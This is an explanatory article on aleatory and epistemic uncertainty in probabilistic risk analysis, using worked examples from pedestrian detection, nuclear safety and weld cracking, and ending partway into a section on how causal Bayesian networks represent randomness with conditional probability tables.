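# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probabilistic safety models, and the stochastic causal nodes that represent randomness

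## What are aleatory and epistemic uncertainty?

Safety engineers who calculate how often a machine will harm someone deal with two kinds of uncertainty. They attribute aleatory uncertainty to chance and epistemic uncertainty to their own lack of knowledge. "Aleatory" comes from the Latin word for dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek word for knowledge.

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector missed one pedestrian in a thousand test encounters, most of them in daylight and dry weather. The engineers do not know whether the miss rate on the roads where people will drive the car is also one in a thousand or as high as one in a hundred.

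Even an engineer who knew the detector's exact miss rate could not say whether it will miss the next pedestrian, because the rate only gives the odds. This is aleatory uncertainty, which a given model treats as chance and which its users do not expect more data to remove. The engineers also do not know the rate itself, but they could find it out. Their doubt about it is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model could reduce.

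Suppose the engineers begin by thinking the two rates equally likely, then log another thousand encounters on the relevant roads and count a single miss. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the probability of exactly one miss is about 0.37. If it is one in a hundred, they should have seen around ten misses, and the probability of seeing only one is about 0.0004. Their odds therefore move from even to roughly 840 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. This arithmetic assumes that the encounters are independent, which might not hold during a run of foggy evenings. The engineers are now nearly certain of the rate, but they still can't tell whether the system will miss the next pedestrian. The chance of that is about one in a thousand, and a million further encounters would leave it about there.

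Structural engineers make a similar distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The wind varies randomly, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness relies on limited knowledge and improves as the records grow. The paper describes aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. This is a stronger claim than the definition above, which makes the boundary depend on the model. Li and colleagues also complain that many authors still confuse the two in reliability calculations, decades after the theory became clear.

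### A missed pedestrian and a car with no fault

The detector in the example is part of the car's perception system, which consists of sensors and the software that turns their data into a list of detected objects. The sensors can include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software is often a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise pedestrians. The car plans and brakes based on the list. A false negative is a real object that the perception system fails to detect. False negatives are dangerous because the car cannot brake for a person who is not on the list.

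The network may get too little information about a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van, even when every sensor, wire and chip works as intended. Safety standards that deal with faults, such as a short circuit or a corrupted memory cell, therefore don't cover this hazard. ISO 21448 covers it under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise from performance limits rather than faults. The standard calls a circumstance that exposes such a limit, like the heavy occlusion behind the van, a triggering condition.

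An engineer can estimate a relay's failure rate from the history of many identical relays. The rate of missed pedestrians is harder to estimate because it depends on how often triggering conditions occur on real roads and on what the network does when they occur, and a new detector has little history of either. The engineers in the example would treat whether a van hides the next pedestrian as chance, but they have not yet learned how badly their detector copes with vans.

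A probabilistic risk model is the place where both kinds of doubt end up. It calculates how often harm will occur from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that shaped the vocabulary of the field, boil the exercise down to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage, which they write as a set of triplets:

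$$R = \{(s_i,\, p_i,\, x_i)\}$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage. For the car, one scenario is that a pedestrian steps out, the detector misses her, and the car hits her without slowing down. A simple model estimates the number of collisions in a year by multiplying the number of pedestrians the car meets by the fraction it misses and by the fraction of misses that end in a collision. (A causal Bayesian network does the same kind of calculation with a graph whose arrows run from cause to effect.) If the miss rate is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the estimated number of collisions.

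Critics of early risk studies made a more basic objection, that the list of scenarios is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category called "other" for every scenario nobody has thought of, and they estimate its frequency from the fact that none of these scenarios has happened yet. They admit that this looks like a logical trick but argue that it is a little more than one, because it replaces an emotional question with a quantity people can reason about. That may be true, but the absence of past events is weak evidence about rare ones. A few hundred reactor-years without such an event provide little basis for distinguishing a rate of one in a thousand years from one in a million.

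### Frequency and degree of belief

The word "probability" in that list of triplets has two meanings, and people have argued over them for at least two hundred years. It can mean a long-run frequency, which is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. It can also mean a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident someone is, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick thought both sides were right and were using one word for different ideas. They proposed calling the share of trials "frequency", even when the trials are imaginary or still to come, and keeping "probability" for the state of knowledge.

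A degree of belief can be measured by comparing it with a lottery. Suppose a blindfolded person is about to draw one coupon from a well-mixed basket of a thousand, numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is defined as the confidence you would have that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. Someone who gives her horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is therefore telling you exactly how confident she is. The scale works even for events that have no frequency, such as a race that will be run only once.

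The two ideas also combine, and the combination matters most for what follows. Imagine that you are going to toss a coin 10,000 times, and somebody asks what share of the tosses will come up heads. The share is a frequency. You do not know it yet, so an honest answer is a curve that spreads your belief over the possible shares. Kaplan and Garrick call this "probability of frequency". Write $\phi$ for the share and $p(\phi)$ for the curve. The probability of heads on the very next toss is then the average of the curve:

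$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \phi\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

You can calculate the single number from the curve, but you can't recover the curve from it because many different curves give the same number. A probability of one half might describe a coin you have tossed a million times or a bent coin you have never seen tossed. For the pedestrian detector, the curve consists of two spikes, at 0.001 and 0.01, with the engineers' belief divided between them. If they divide it equally, the average is 0.0055, a miss rate none of them thinks is correct.

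Risk analysts commonly use frequencies for aleatory uncertainty and degrees of belief for epistemic uncertainty, as Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) report in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*. This pairing is convenient and fits the detector well, but it is a convention that the two definitions don't require.

Degrees of belief can express both kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, illustrates this with a coin toss. Before the toss, all the uncertainty about heads or tails is aleatory. After the toss, while a hand still covers the coin, all of it is epistemic, because the coin has landed and you just haven't seen it. A sensible person would accept the same bet at both moments, so a probability of one half can express chance before the toss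 and ignorance after it.

Frequencies also depend partly on judgement. Flage and colleagues quote the statistician Robert Winkler, who pointed out that anyone who applies the frequency interpretation must first make subjective assumptions. For example, to give the detector a single miss rate, someone has to decide that a child at dusk and an adult at noon belong to the same series of trials. Someone else could split the series and get two rates.

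Lack of knowledge also doesn't have to be expressed as a probability. An engineer who knows only that the miss rate lies between 0.001 and 0.01 might prefer to report that interval. Flage and colleagues list several formal alternatives to probability, and add that risk analysts have not broadly accepted them. Practitioners still disagree about which to use. In an e-mail exchange that began with a talk by a U.S. nuclear regulator (Kaizer, 2020, *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*), Ullrika Sahlin gives the standard pairing of each kind of uncertainty with a kind of mathematics. Edoardo Patelli doubts that the kind of uncertainty determines the mathematics, because rounding error in a computation seems irreducible to him, and therefore aleatory, yet an interval describes it best. Scott Ferson answers that a finer computation would reduce the error, so it was never aleatory, and they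 do not resolve the disagreement.

### How the distinction entered risk analysis

Nuclear power brought these ideas into safety engineering. According to the National Academies, probabilistic risk assessment already had a long history in aerospace when Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study brought it to public prominence in 1975. The study presented its results as risk curves, which showed how often accidents would kill at least a given number of people.

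Readers of such curves tended to ask how confident the analysts were in them. Kaplan and Garrick note that this was the major criticism in an official review of the Reactor Safety Study. They found the question awkward because, if the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence, the critic seems to be asking how confident the analyst is in his own confidence, and it is hard to see what that would mean.

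Kaplan and Garrick treat the curve as a frequency. If the plant could be run many times, counting how often each level of damage occurred would give a definite curve. Nobody has seen that curve, so the analyst draws a family of curves to express what he believes about it. A curve labelled 0.90, for example, means that he is 90% confident that the true frequencies are no higher. Each curve describes chance (aleatory uncertainty), and the spread between the curves describes lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), although Kaplan and Garrick do not use those terms.

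In 1990 George Apostolakis, a specialist in nuclear safety, wrote in a passage quoted by Flage and colleagues that there is "only one kind of uncertainty stemming from our lack of knowledge". He argued that every probability is a degree of belief, and that analysts separate kinds of probability for their own convenience when they study complicated systems. This is closer to a modest defence of the distinction than a rejection of it, because analysts can find the two labels useful without believing that nature contains two sorts of uncertainty.

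Apostolakis later served on the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which turned the distinction into a working rule. In the 1980s two large studies, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), had estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their average results differed significantly for most sites, and several follow-up studies failed to explain why. This was uncomfortable for regulators who had to act on the numbers. In 1993 two federal agencies and EPRI set up the committee, seven people chaired by Robert Budnitz, to recommend a better method.

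*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) attributes the disagreement mainly to procedure rather than earth science. It defines epistemic uncertainties as those that research and better earthquake data could in principle reduce, and aleatory uncertainties as those that "for all practical purposes" nobody can reduce or know in detail. In the report's thought experiment, analysts have several thousand years of earthquake records and ground-motion recordings from the site. Their epistemic uncertainty would shrink almost to nothing, but they still could not say how hard the ground will shake next year.

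The committee wanted users to see the two kinds separately. For example, suppose that damaging events arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$ per year, so the probability of no event in $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The analysts assign probability 0.4 to $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.6 to $\lambda = 0.001$. Over a century, the probability of no event is about 37% at the higher rate and about 90% at the lower one, and the weighted average is 69%. Budnitz and colleagues regard a report of the average alone as incomplete when the epistemic uncertainty is very large. They would give the decision maker both results with their weights, to show that the 69% combines two quite different beliefs about the site.

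Analysts can misunderstand one another when they don't specify which kind of uncertainty they mean. In a study of the Peach Bottom 2 reactor, a group of experts had to judge the internal pressure at which the containment building would fail, and they distributed weights over five possible pressures. A weight could represent an expert's belief that this was the one true failure pressure, which is epistemic uncertainty, or the share of occasions on which the building would fail at that pressure, which is aleatory uncertainty. The same set of weights could represent either, so the two were easy to confuse. The experts interpreted the weights differently and argued at length before they decided that the random variation was generally small and dropped it.

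Budnitz and colleagues concluded that an analysis which does not deal properly with both kinds of uncertainty "must be considered inadequate". Aldama-Bustos and Douglas later compared the epistemic uncertainty in thirty earthquake-hazard studies of individual sites, and half of those studies had followed the Budnitz guidelines. The National Academies reviewers agreed that experts should lay out their doubts in full while they weigh rival models, but were less persuaded that the two kinds of uncertainty need to be kept separate in the final result. Rigorous separation takes far more effort and expertise than most hazard studies have available, and the reviewers thought Budnitz's committee had never clearly explained why the people who use the results need it.

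## What does separating them change in a risk calculation?

Separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty does not change the risk calculated for a single event. If engineers' beliefs about a pedestrian detector's miss rate average 0.0055, they should bet on the next pedestrian exactly as they would if they knew the rate was 0.0055. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, treated this as a requirement of consistency. He defined an uncertain probability as a number that you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. Until you know it, the only consistent probability for a single event is the mean of the values you think it might have.

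Separating the two kinds of uncertainty matters when a calculation involves more than one event. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and you think the two equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5. If the coin lands heads, 0.6 becomes more likely to be the true value, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.52. Someone certain that the coin was fair would stay at 0.5. In Howard's nuclear example, the failure of one plant significantly raises the probability that the analyst must assign to the failure of another plant in the same group.

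Safety calculations are full of second events, because engineers install backups and people use machines for years.

### Two sensors with one unknown failure rate

Suppose a car has two sensors of the same model and loses sight of the road only if both fail on the same trip. If the engineers know that each sensor fails with probability 0.01 per trip, independently of the other, they can multiply the two probabilities to get a 0.0001 probability that both fail.

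Now suppose they don't know the failure probability $p$, but they do know that it is the same for both sensors, because one factory made them to one design. They give a credence of 0.9 to $p = 0.001$ and a credence of 0.1 to $p = 0.091$, which would mean that the design has a serious weakness. The average is still 0.01, and an engineer who squares the average still gets 0.0001. This is the wrong answer. For any given value of $p$ the sensors both fail with probability $p^2$, so the engineer has to square first and average afterwards:

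$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[p^2] = 0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.091^2 \approx 0.00083$$

That is about eight times as often. The gap follows from the definition of variance, the average squared distance of $p$ from its mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = E\big[(p - E[p])^2\big] = E[p^2] - (E[p])^2$$

Rearranging gives

$$E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

With these numbers, the squared mean is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.000729. Squaring the mean leaves out the variance, which is never negative, so this mistake never makes a pair of redundant sensors look less safe than it is.

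The two sensors are linked only through the engineers' uncertainty about the design, since no wire connects them and neither affects the other. Before anything fails, the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the design is weak. Once one sensor fails, they should raise that to 91%, and the probability that the other will fail on the same trip rises from 0.01 to about 0.083. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) state in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that, in general, epistemic uncertainty can make random events statistically dependent, and that analysts who mischaracterize the uncertainty may miss this dependence. They consider this more important than the everyday use of the two labels, which is to identify the uncertainties that further work could reduce.

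Adding a third identical sensor helps less when the sensors share an unknown failure rate. With a known failure probability of 0.01, the third sensor would cut the chance of total failure by a factor of 100. With the shared unknown rate, the reduction is only a factor of 11, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the design is weak, which would make every copy weak.

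A backup of a different design lowers the calculated risk. If the engineers' uncertainty about one sensor is independent of their uncertainty about the other, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the result returns to 0.0001. These uncertainties are seldom fully independent in practice, since two manufacturers might buy the same chip or test in the same dry climate. The correction is needed wherever one unknown probability enters a risk model more than once, including in the probability tables of a causal Bayesian network.

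### One risk met sixty times

Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in its first month, and its owners plan to run it for sixty months. If the 5% is a fresh chance each month, the probability of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

But the same 5% for the first month could instead express doubt about one fixed fact, whether the machine has a fatal design flaw. Suppose the flaw, if it exists, would cause a disaster in the first month, and the machine is otherwise safe. The probability of a disaster over sixty months is then still 5%, and owners who get through the first month face no further risk.

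In an intermediate case, the owners think the monthly risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The risk in the first month is again 5%, but the total risk over sixty months is about 50%. A year without a disaster would lower the probability they give the 10% figure from one half to about 22%, and the risk for the next month to 2.2%.

Ignorance lowers the total here, although it raised the chance that both sensors would fail. Both effects occur because a shared unknown makes failures cluster, with several if the true value is unfavorable and few or none if it is favorable. Clustering raises the chance that everything fails, which is the relevant risk for backups, but lowers the chance of at least one failure, which is the relevant risk for repeated exposure.

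The analyst cannot choose the correct calculation from the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" alone, however, and needs to know what stays the same from one exposure to the next. A factory machine might spoil one part in twenty at random, but this happens only when the part is made. A part that came out sound stays sound, so this risk does not accumulate with use. A program with no randomness in it might crash on 1% of possible inputs, and nobody knows which ones. That uncertainty is entirely epistemic, yet each new input carries a fresh risk of roughly 1%, so the risk accumulates.

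For rare harms, the distinction may hardly affect the total lifetime risk. Suppose engineers assign a credence of 0.9 to a building's yearly collapse probability being 0.00001 and 0.1 to its being 0.00091, for an average of 0.0001. Over fifty years, the correct calculation gives a collapse probability of about 0.0049, while treating the average as a known yearly rate gives 0.0050. The uncertainty is proportionally as wide as it was for the sensors, where the same shortcut was wrong by a factor of eight.

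### A simulation inside a simulation

Most risk models are too complicated for this kind of arithmetic, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts the failures. To separate ignorance from chance, they can put one simulation inside another.

Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, explain the method with a nuclear plant's pipe. The pipe leaks once a crack has started and has grown through the wall, so the time to a leak is

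$$T_L = T_I + \frac{W}{R}$$

where $T_I$ is the time until the crack starts, $W$ the thickness of the wall and $R$ the speed at which the crack grows. The wall is 40 mm thick. The growth speed varies around 5 mm a month, so a crack needs about eight months to get through. The starting time is far more variable. It follows a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that engineers often use for times to failure, with a scale of 480 months and a shape parameter of 3. The shape parameter controls how tightly the starting times cluster.

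If the engineers are sure of all these numbers, one ordinary simulation is enough. After ten million runs, Jyrkama and Pandey put the probability of a leak within sixty years at 0.96. The leak time has a 95% chance of falling between 150 and 750 months, and that range reflects aleatory uncertainty.

Now suppose the engineers have estimated the shape parameter from limited data. They believe it is around 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The nested simulation then works as follows:

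1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one value of the shape parameter from the engineers' beliefs about it, say 3.4.
2. In the inner loop, it holds that value fixed, draws many starting times and growth speeds, and calculates a leak time for each pair.
3. It works out what share of these simulated pipes has leaked by each month, which gives one S-shaped curve.
4. It goes back to the outer loop, draws another shape parameter and repeats the process.

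A hundred outer draws give a hundred curves, a computed version of the family that Kaplan and Garrick used for reactor accidents. Each curve shows how leak times vary by chance if its shape parameter is the true one. The spread between the curves at a given month shows the engineers' uncertainty about that parameter. At 200 months, the middle 90% of the curves should lie between roughly 3% and 13%, which is the range of leak probabilities the engineers find credible. The average of the curves at that month is the probability they should use for a single pipe.

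Some of the spread is simulation noise. The sampling error at 200 months is about three percentage points when each curve is based on 50 simulated pipes, and about a quarter of a point when it is based on 10,000. Jyrkama and Pandey ran the calculation with both numbers, and the larger one reduced the overall spread. The part that comes from not knowing the shape parameter remained, and only more data about real pipes would reduce it.

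An analyst who wants only the average does not need two loops. A single simulation of the redundant sensors gives the correct 0.00083 if each run draws one failure rate and uses it for both sensors. If each sensor gets its own draw, the result drops to 0.0001. The second loop shows the spread, but it multiplies the computing time.

The range of possible failure probabilities can be very wide even when the inputs look well known. Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength averages 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and whose load averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. It fails with probability 0.0027. They then let both averages and the standard deviation of the strength vary by 10% in either direction, and the standard deviation of the load by 25%. They calculated bounds on the failure probability directly, without a nested simulation, and got a range of about 0.00005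 to 0.028. They considered this range too uninformative for a meaningful analysis.

### When the bounds depend on the labels

Jyrkama and Pandey, of the University of Waterloo, wrote their paper largely to warn that a band around a curve may not show how confident we can be in the result, although people tend to read it that way.

In the pipe example, if the shape parameter is known to be exactly 3, the leak probability for any given month is a fixed number. If the model is right, the only uncertainty about that number is sampling error from the simulation. But an analyst can still label the starting time of the crack "epistemic" and draw it in the outer loop. The software for xLPR, an American project on the rupture of reactor pipes, lets users label many of its variables as either aleatory or epistemic.

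Jyrkama and Pandey tried this, with each outer draw fixing the month when the crack starts. The pipe leaked about eight months later, so each curve rose almost vertically, and the rises were spread over several decades. At month 400, almost all the curves are at either 0% or 100%, and the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles fills the whole graph. They then swapped the labels and drew the growth speed in the outer loop. Apart from sampling noise, the curves at month 400 should now lie between about 41% and 43%. The average curve was the same both times, because averaging over every possible starting time gives the same overall probability as averaging over every possible growth speed.

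Both bands come from the same model with the same inputs, but an engineer who saw only the wide band would think the leak probability was almost completely unknown, and one who saw only the narrow band would think it was firmly established. Jyrkama and Pandey therefore call these bands "sensitivity bounds". The bands show which variable has more influence on the leak time, here the starting time, but they do not measure confidence in the leak probability.

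The University of Waterloo's short summary of the argument, *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, attributes the trouble to arbitrary labels. The group's 2016 journal article, *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, bases the argument on a distinction between first-order and second-order problems. In a first-order problem, the analyst knows the distribution of every input. In a second-order problem, the parameters of those distributions are themselves uncertain, as the shape parameter was above. The bands reflect real doubt about the probability only in second-order problems.

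The warning is right for the example, in which starting times vary from pipe to pipe in a known way. It applies less when the variable in the outer loop has a fixed value that somebody could find out. For example, welding leaves stress in the metal, and welds made by one procedure might all have much the same stress. If nobody has measured that stress, the engineers are unsure what share of the plant's welds will crack, and a wide band correctly represents their uncertainty. So an analyst may put an input in the outer loop, but needs a reason to do so.

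### The same weld under eight classifications

Some risk analysts think doubtful aleatory or epistemic labels are unimportant if a study's insights come out the same either way. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson tested that view at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2012). A conventional reactor risk model is built from failure probabilities, so its structure suggests which label to give each uncertainty. The laboratory was helping to develop models made largely of deterministic physical equations with uncertain inputs, which give an analyst much less guidance.

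The test case was a weld in a pipe that connects to a reactor's pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The model calculates when a crack starts, how deep it is after sixty years, and what internal pressure would then burst the weld. Unwin and colleagues defined eight cases. In the first seven, they gave each input the same distribution and changed only which inputs were labelled aleatory and which epistemic. One case treated all the main inputs as aleatory, another treated them all as epistemic, and the other five mixed the two. One of the mixed cases, for example, treated only the stress left over from welding as epistemic. The random timing of the crack and its position around the pipe stayed in the inner loop in every case. In the eighth case, two of the inputs varied by chance, but the parameters of their distributions were uncertain. Each case used 3,000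 outer draws, with 3,000 inner draws for each, and so produced nine million burst pressures.

Unwin and colleagues then compared several summaries that a decision maker might use. When they pooled all nine million results and ignored the aleatory and epistemic labels, the cases were nearly identical. For example, the share of welds that developed a crack within sixty years stayed between 96.17% and 96.26% in the seven cases with matching inputs. They concede that this is close to trivial, because the pooled result does not use the labels.

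The summaries that did use the separation varied widely between cases. One was the average burst pressure for each outer draw, which gives a spread of possible averages. A cautious decision maker might want the pressure that the true average exceeds with 95% probability. That pressure differed by more than 30 megapascals between cases, roughly twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. The cases fell into two clusters, depending mainly on whether the welding stress was treated as chance or as ignorance.

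Unwin and colleagues had hoped that a doubly cautious figure, such as the 5th percentile of the 5th percentiles, might be more stable. This was hard to compare across cases because about 17% of the simulated welds had cracked right through, which the model records as a burst pressure of zero. When they used 25th percentiles instead, the cases came closer together, but not close enough for them to call the result robust.

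They conclude that keeping the distinction in models like this one requires more consistent and defensible grounds for labeling each input aleatory or epistemic. They studied one simplified model, and when they found no published uncertainty for an input, they usually let it vary by 10% either way. This assumption has little effect on the main result, because the distribution for the welding stress came from an earlier study of such welds. A bigger limitation is that the study had no acceptance limit for the weld, so it is unclear whether a shift of 30 megapascals would have changed a pass-or-fail decision.

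The National Academies reviewers doubted the separation partly because of a similar difficulty in earthquake studies, where the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analysts select. Whether the labels affect a decision depends on the rule the result must satisfy. A limit on the average failure probability of a single weld gives the same verdict however the inputs are labelled. But the labels can change the verdict if the rule requires 95% confidence that the failure probability is below some limit, so a regulator writing such a rule also has to specify which unknowns belong in the outer loop.

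## How does a stochastic node in a causal Bayesian network represent randomness?

A single formula was enough to connect the three quantities that a pipe leak depends on, but whether a detector misses a pedestrian depends on many circumstances, such as weather, light and traffic, which also influence one another. Engineers can describe these with a causal Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with a table at each node that represents randomness as probabilities. Someone who knows the state of every direct cause of a stochastic node can look up the probability of each outcome, but can't tell which outcome will occur.

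### Nodes, arrows and tables

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) presents a network with three nodes, each a variable with a fixed list of states. Weather is sun, rain or snow. Luminance, the intensity of the light from an object, is low, medium or high. Perception is a true positive if a camera-based detector finds the object and a false negative if it doesn't.

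Arrows run from cause to effect. Weather has an arrow to luminance, because snow clouds darken a scene, and another to perception, because falling snow also hides objects directly. Luminance has an arrow to perception too. A node's direct causes are called its parents, so the parents of perception are weather and luminance. Weather has no parents. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a variable in a loop would be one of its own causes.

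Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its states for each combination of its parents' states. Here are the three tables side by side, with numbers that Gansch and colleagues invented for illustration:

| Weather | Probability | Low luminance | Medium luminance | High luminance | Miss rate at low | Miss rate at medium | Miss rate at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
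| Sun | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.105 |

In sunshine, for example, 55% of objects have high luminance, and the detector misses 4% of those. To get the probability of a complete situation, you multiply one entry from each table. The probability that the sun is shining, the object is bright and the detector misses it is

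$$0.6 \times 0.55 \times 0.04 = 0.0132$$

Adding up the probability of a miss across all nine combinations of weather and luminance gives an overall false-negative rate of 5.5%.

The same multiplication works for a network of any size. If the nodes are $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the probability of a complete set of states is

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

This formula is called the factorization because it splits one large probability distribution into a factor for each node. It relies on an assumption that *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) calls the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once you know the states of a node's parents, you learn nothing more about the node from any other node that is not one of its effects.

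The three-node network does not use this assumption, because an arrow already joins every pair of nodes. The assumption matters in Gansch and colleagues' main example, a seven-node perception system. Object size and traffic density influence how much of the object is hidden (occlusion). Object size and occlusion determine how likely sensor 1 is to miss the object, and traffic density and object distance do the same for sensor 2. A fusion node combines the two sensors' results. The seven variables have 432 possible combinations of states, so listing every probability separately would take 431 independent numbers, while the factorization needs only 42.

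Probabilities alone do not determine the direction of the arrows. An analyst can reverse the arrow between luminance and perception and recalculate the tables with Bayes' theorem, and every combination of states will keep the same probability. Either direction is acceptable in an ordinary Bayesian network, but in a causal one the arrow must run from luminance to perception, because light affects the camera and a missed object does not change the light. Gansch and colleagues would have experts draw the graph but would estimate the tables from data, because people's judgements of probabilities are prone to bias.

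### An AND gate and a fusion node

Safety engineers traced failures with graphs called fault trees long before they adopted Bayesian networks. They assume that the system has failed in a specific way and work backwards to the component failures that could have caused it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) compares this to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing a crime. Logic gates connect the component failures to the system failure. The output of an AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail, and the output of an OR gate fails if at least one input fails.

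The only randomness in a fault tree is at the bottom, where each component fails with some probability. The gates then determine every event above the components. Shachter and Bertrand (2013), in *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, describe this as a deterministic logical skeleton with uncertain components.

*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) shows that any fault tree can be rewritten as a Bayesian network. Each component becomes a node without parents, and its probability table holds the component's failure probability. Each gate becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. The paper's example is an industrial controller with three processing channels, a device that takes a majority vote among them, and two power supplies. After 400,000 hours of operation, the chance of having failed is about 18% for a given processor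 and about 22% for the whole controller.

Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If the controller has failed, the probability that a given processor is faulty rises from 18% to 38%, and the probability that the voting device is faulty rises from 2.6% to 11.8%. A fault tree contains enough information to calculate these updated probabilities, but Portinale and Bobbio note that fault tree software usually does not report them.

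The important difference for randomness is that a Bayesian network allows numbers between zero and one in the tables above the bottom level. The fusion node of Gansch and colleagues resembles an AND gate, since the system should miss an object only if both sensors miss it. These are the probabilities of a miss for the two kinds of node:

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | AND gate | Fusion node |
|---|---|---|---|
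| Misses | Misses | 1 | 0.95 |
| Misses | Detects | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Detects | Misses | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Detects | Detects | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both sensors miss each of two pedestrians. The AND gate gives the same output both times, but the fusion node could give different outputs, because 5% of the time the system still finds an object that both sensors missed. A fusion algorithm might do this by adding two signals that were each too faint to count as a detection.

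Gansch and colleagues attribute these probabilities between 0 and 1 to the network's level of detail. The network describes objects in a camera image but leaves out the pixels and bits that the software processes. Two situations that look identical in the network can therefore differ in ways that affect the result, and the probabilities account for this missing detail.

In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) learned the tables of a similar network from lidar recordings, and they write that this stochastic attribute "helps modeling aleatory uncertainty". In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) criticize fault trees because their deterministic links between cause and effect cannot represent less certain relationships.

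An ordinary network represents aleatory uncertainty but treats every probability in its tables as known, because a single probability such as 0.95 cannot show how sure the engineers are of it.

### The same randomness as a hidden input

There is another way to write a stochastic node, which keeps the rule for the node deterministic and moves the randomness into an extra input:

$$Y = f(\text{parents of } Y,\ U)$$

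Here $f$ is a deterministic function, and $U$ is a noise term, a random quantity independent of the parents and of the noise terms at other nodes. A set of such equations is a structural causal model.

The fusion node can be written this way. Let $U$ be a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The function then works as follows:

1. If both sensors miss the object, the output is a miss whenever $U$ is below 0.95.
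2. If exactly one sensor misses it, the output is a miss whenever $U$ is below 0.0001.
3. If both sensors detect it, the output is always a detection.

Anyone who knew $U$ could predict every output exactly, but without $U$ the probability of a miss is 0.95, 0.0001 or 0, as listed in the fusion node's table. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes the general step of averaging over the unknown noise, which turns the equation into a conditional probability. Conversely, a suitable function and noise term can reproduce any conditional probability table. The arithmetic is the same whether the noise represents variables that the modeller ignored or inherent randomness, which are interpretations given in *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (2020).

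The noise terms must be independent of one another, or the factorization fails. Suppose a film of dirt on a windscreen affects two cameras behind it, but the engineers left the dirt out of the network. The dirt then becomes part of both cameras' noise terms, and the cameras tend to miss the same objects. Multiplying the entries in their separate tables would underestimate how often both fail. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) links independent noises to the assumption that no common cause is missing, and says that leaving one out can make the noises dependent.

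Engineers can fix this by adding the common cause as a node. In the seven-node network of Gansch and colleagues, the common cause is traffic density: heavy traffic hides objects from sensor 1 and makes sensor 2 less reliable. According to their tables, sensor 1 misses about 1.50% of objects and sensor 2 about 1.22%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both sensors miss 1.83 objects in every 10,000, but the full calculation, which accounts for traffic, gives 1.93. This gap is much smaller than it was for two identical sensors with an unknown failure rate.

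### A short rule for a long table

A node's conditional probability table grows exponentially with the number of parents. If a node has $n$ parents with two states each, its table needs $2^n$ rows, so ten parents require 1,024 rows and twenty require more than a million. Ten parents with three states each require 59,049 rows. No expert could fill in a table that large, and most of its rows would describe combinations that rarely occur in the data.

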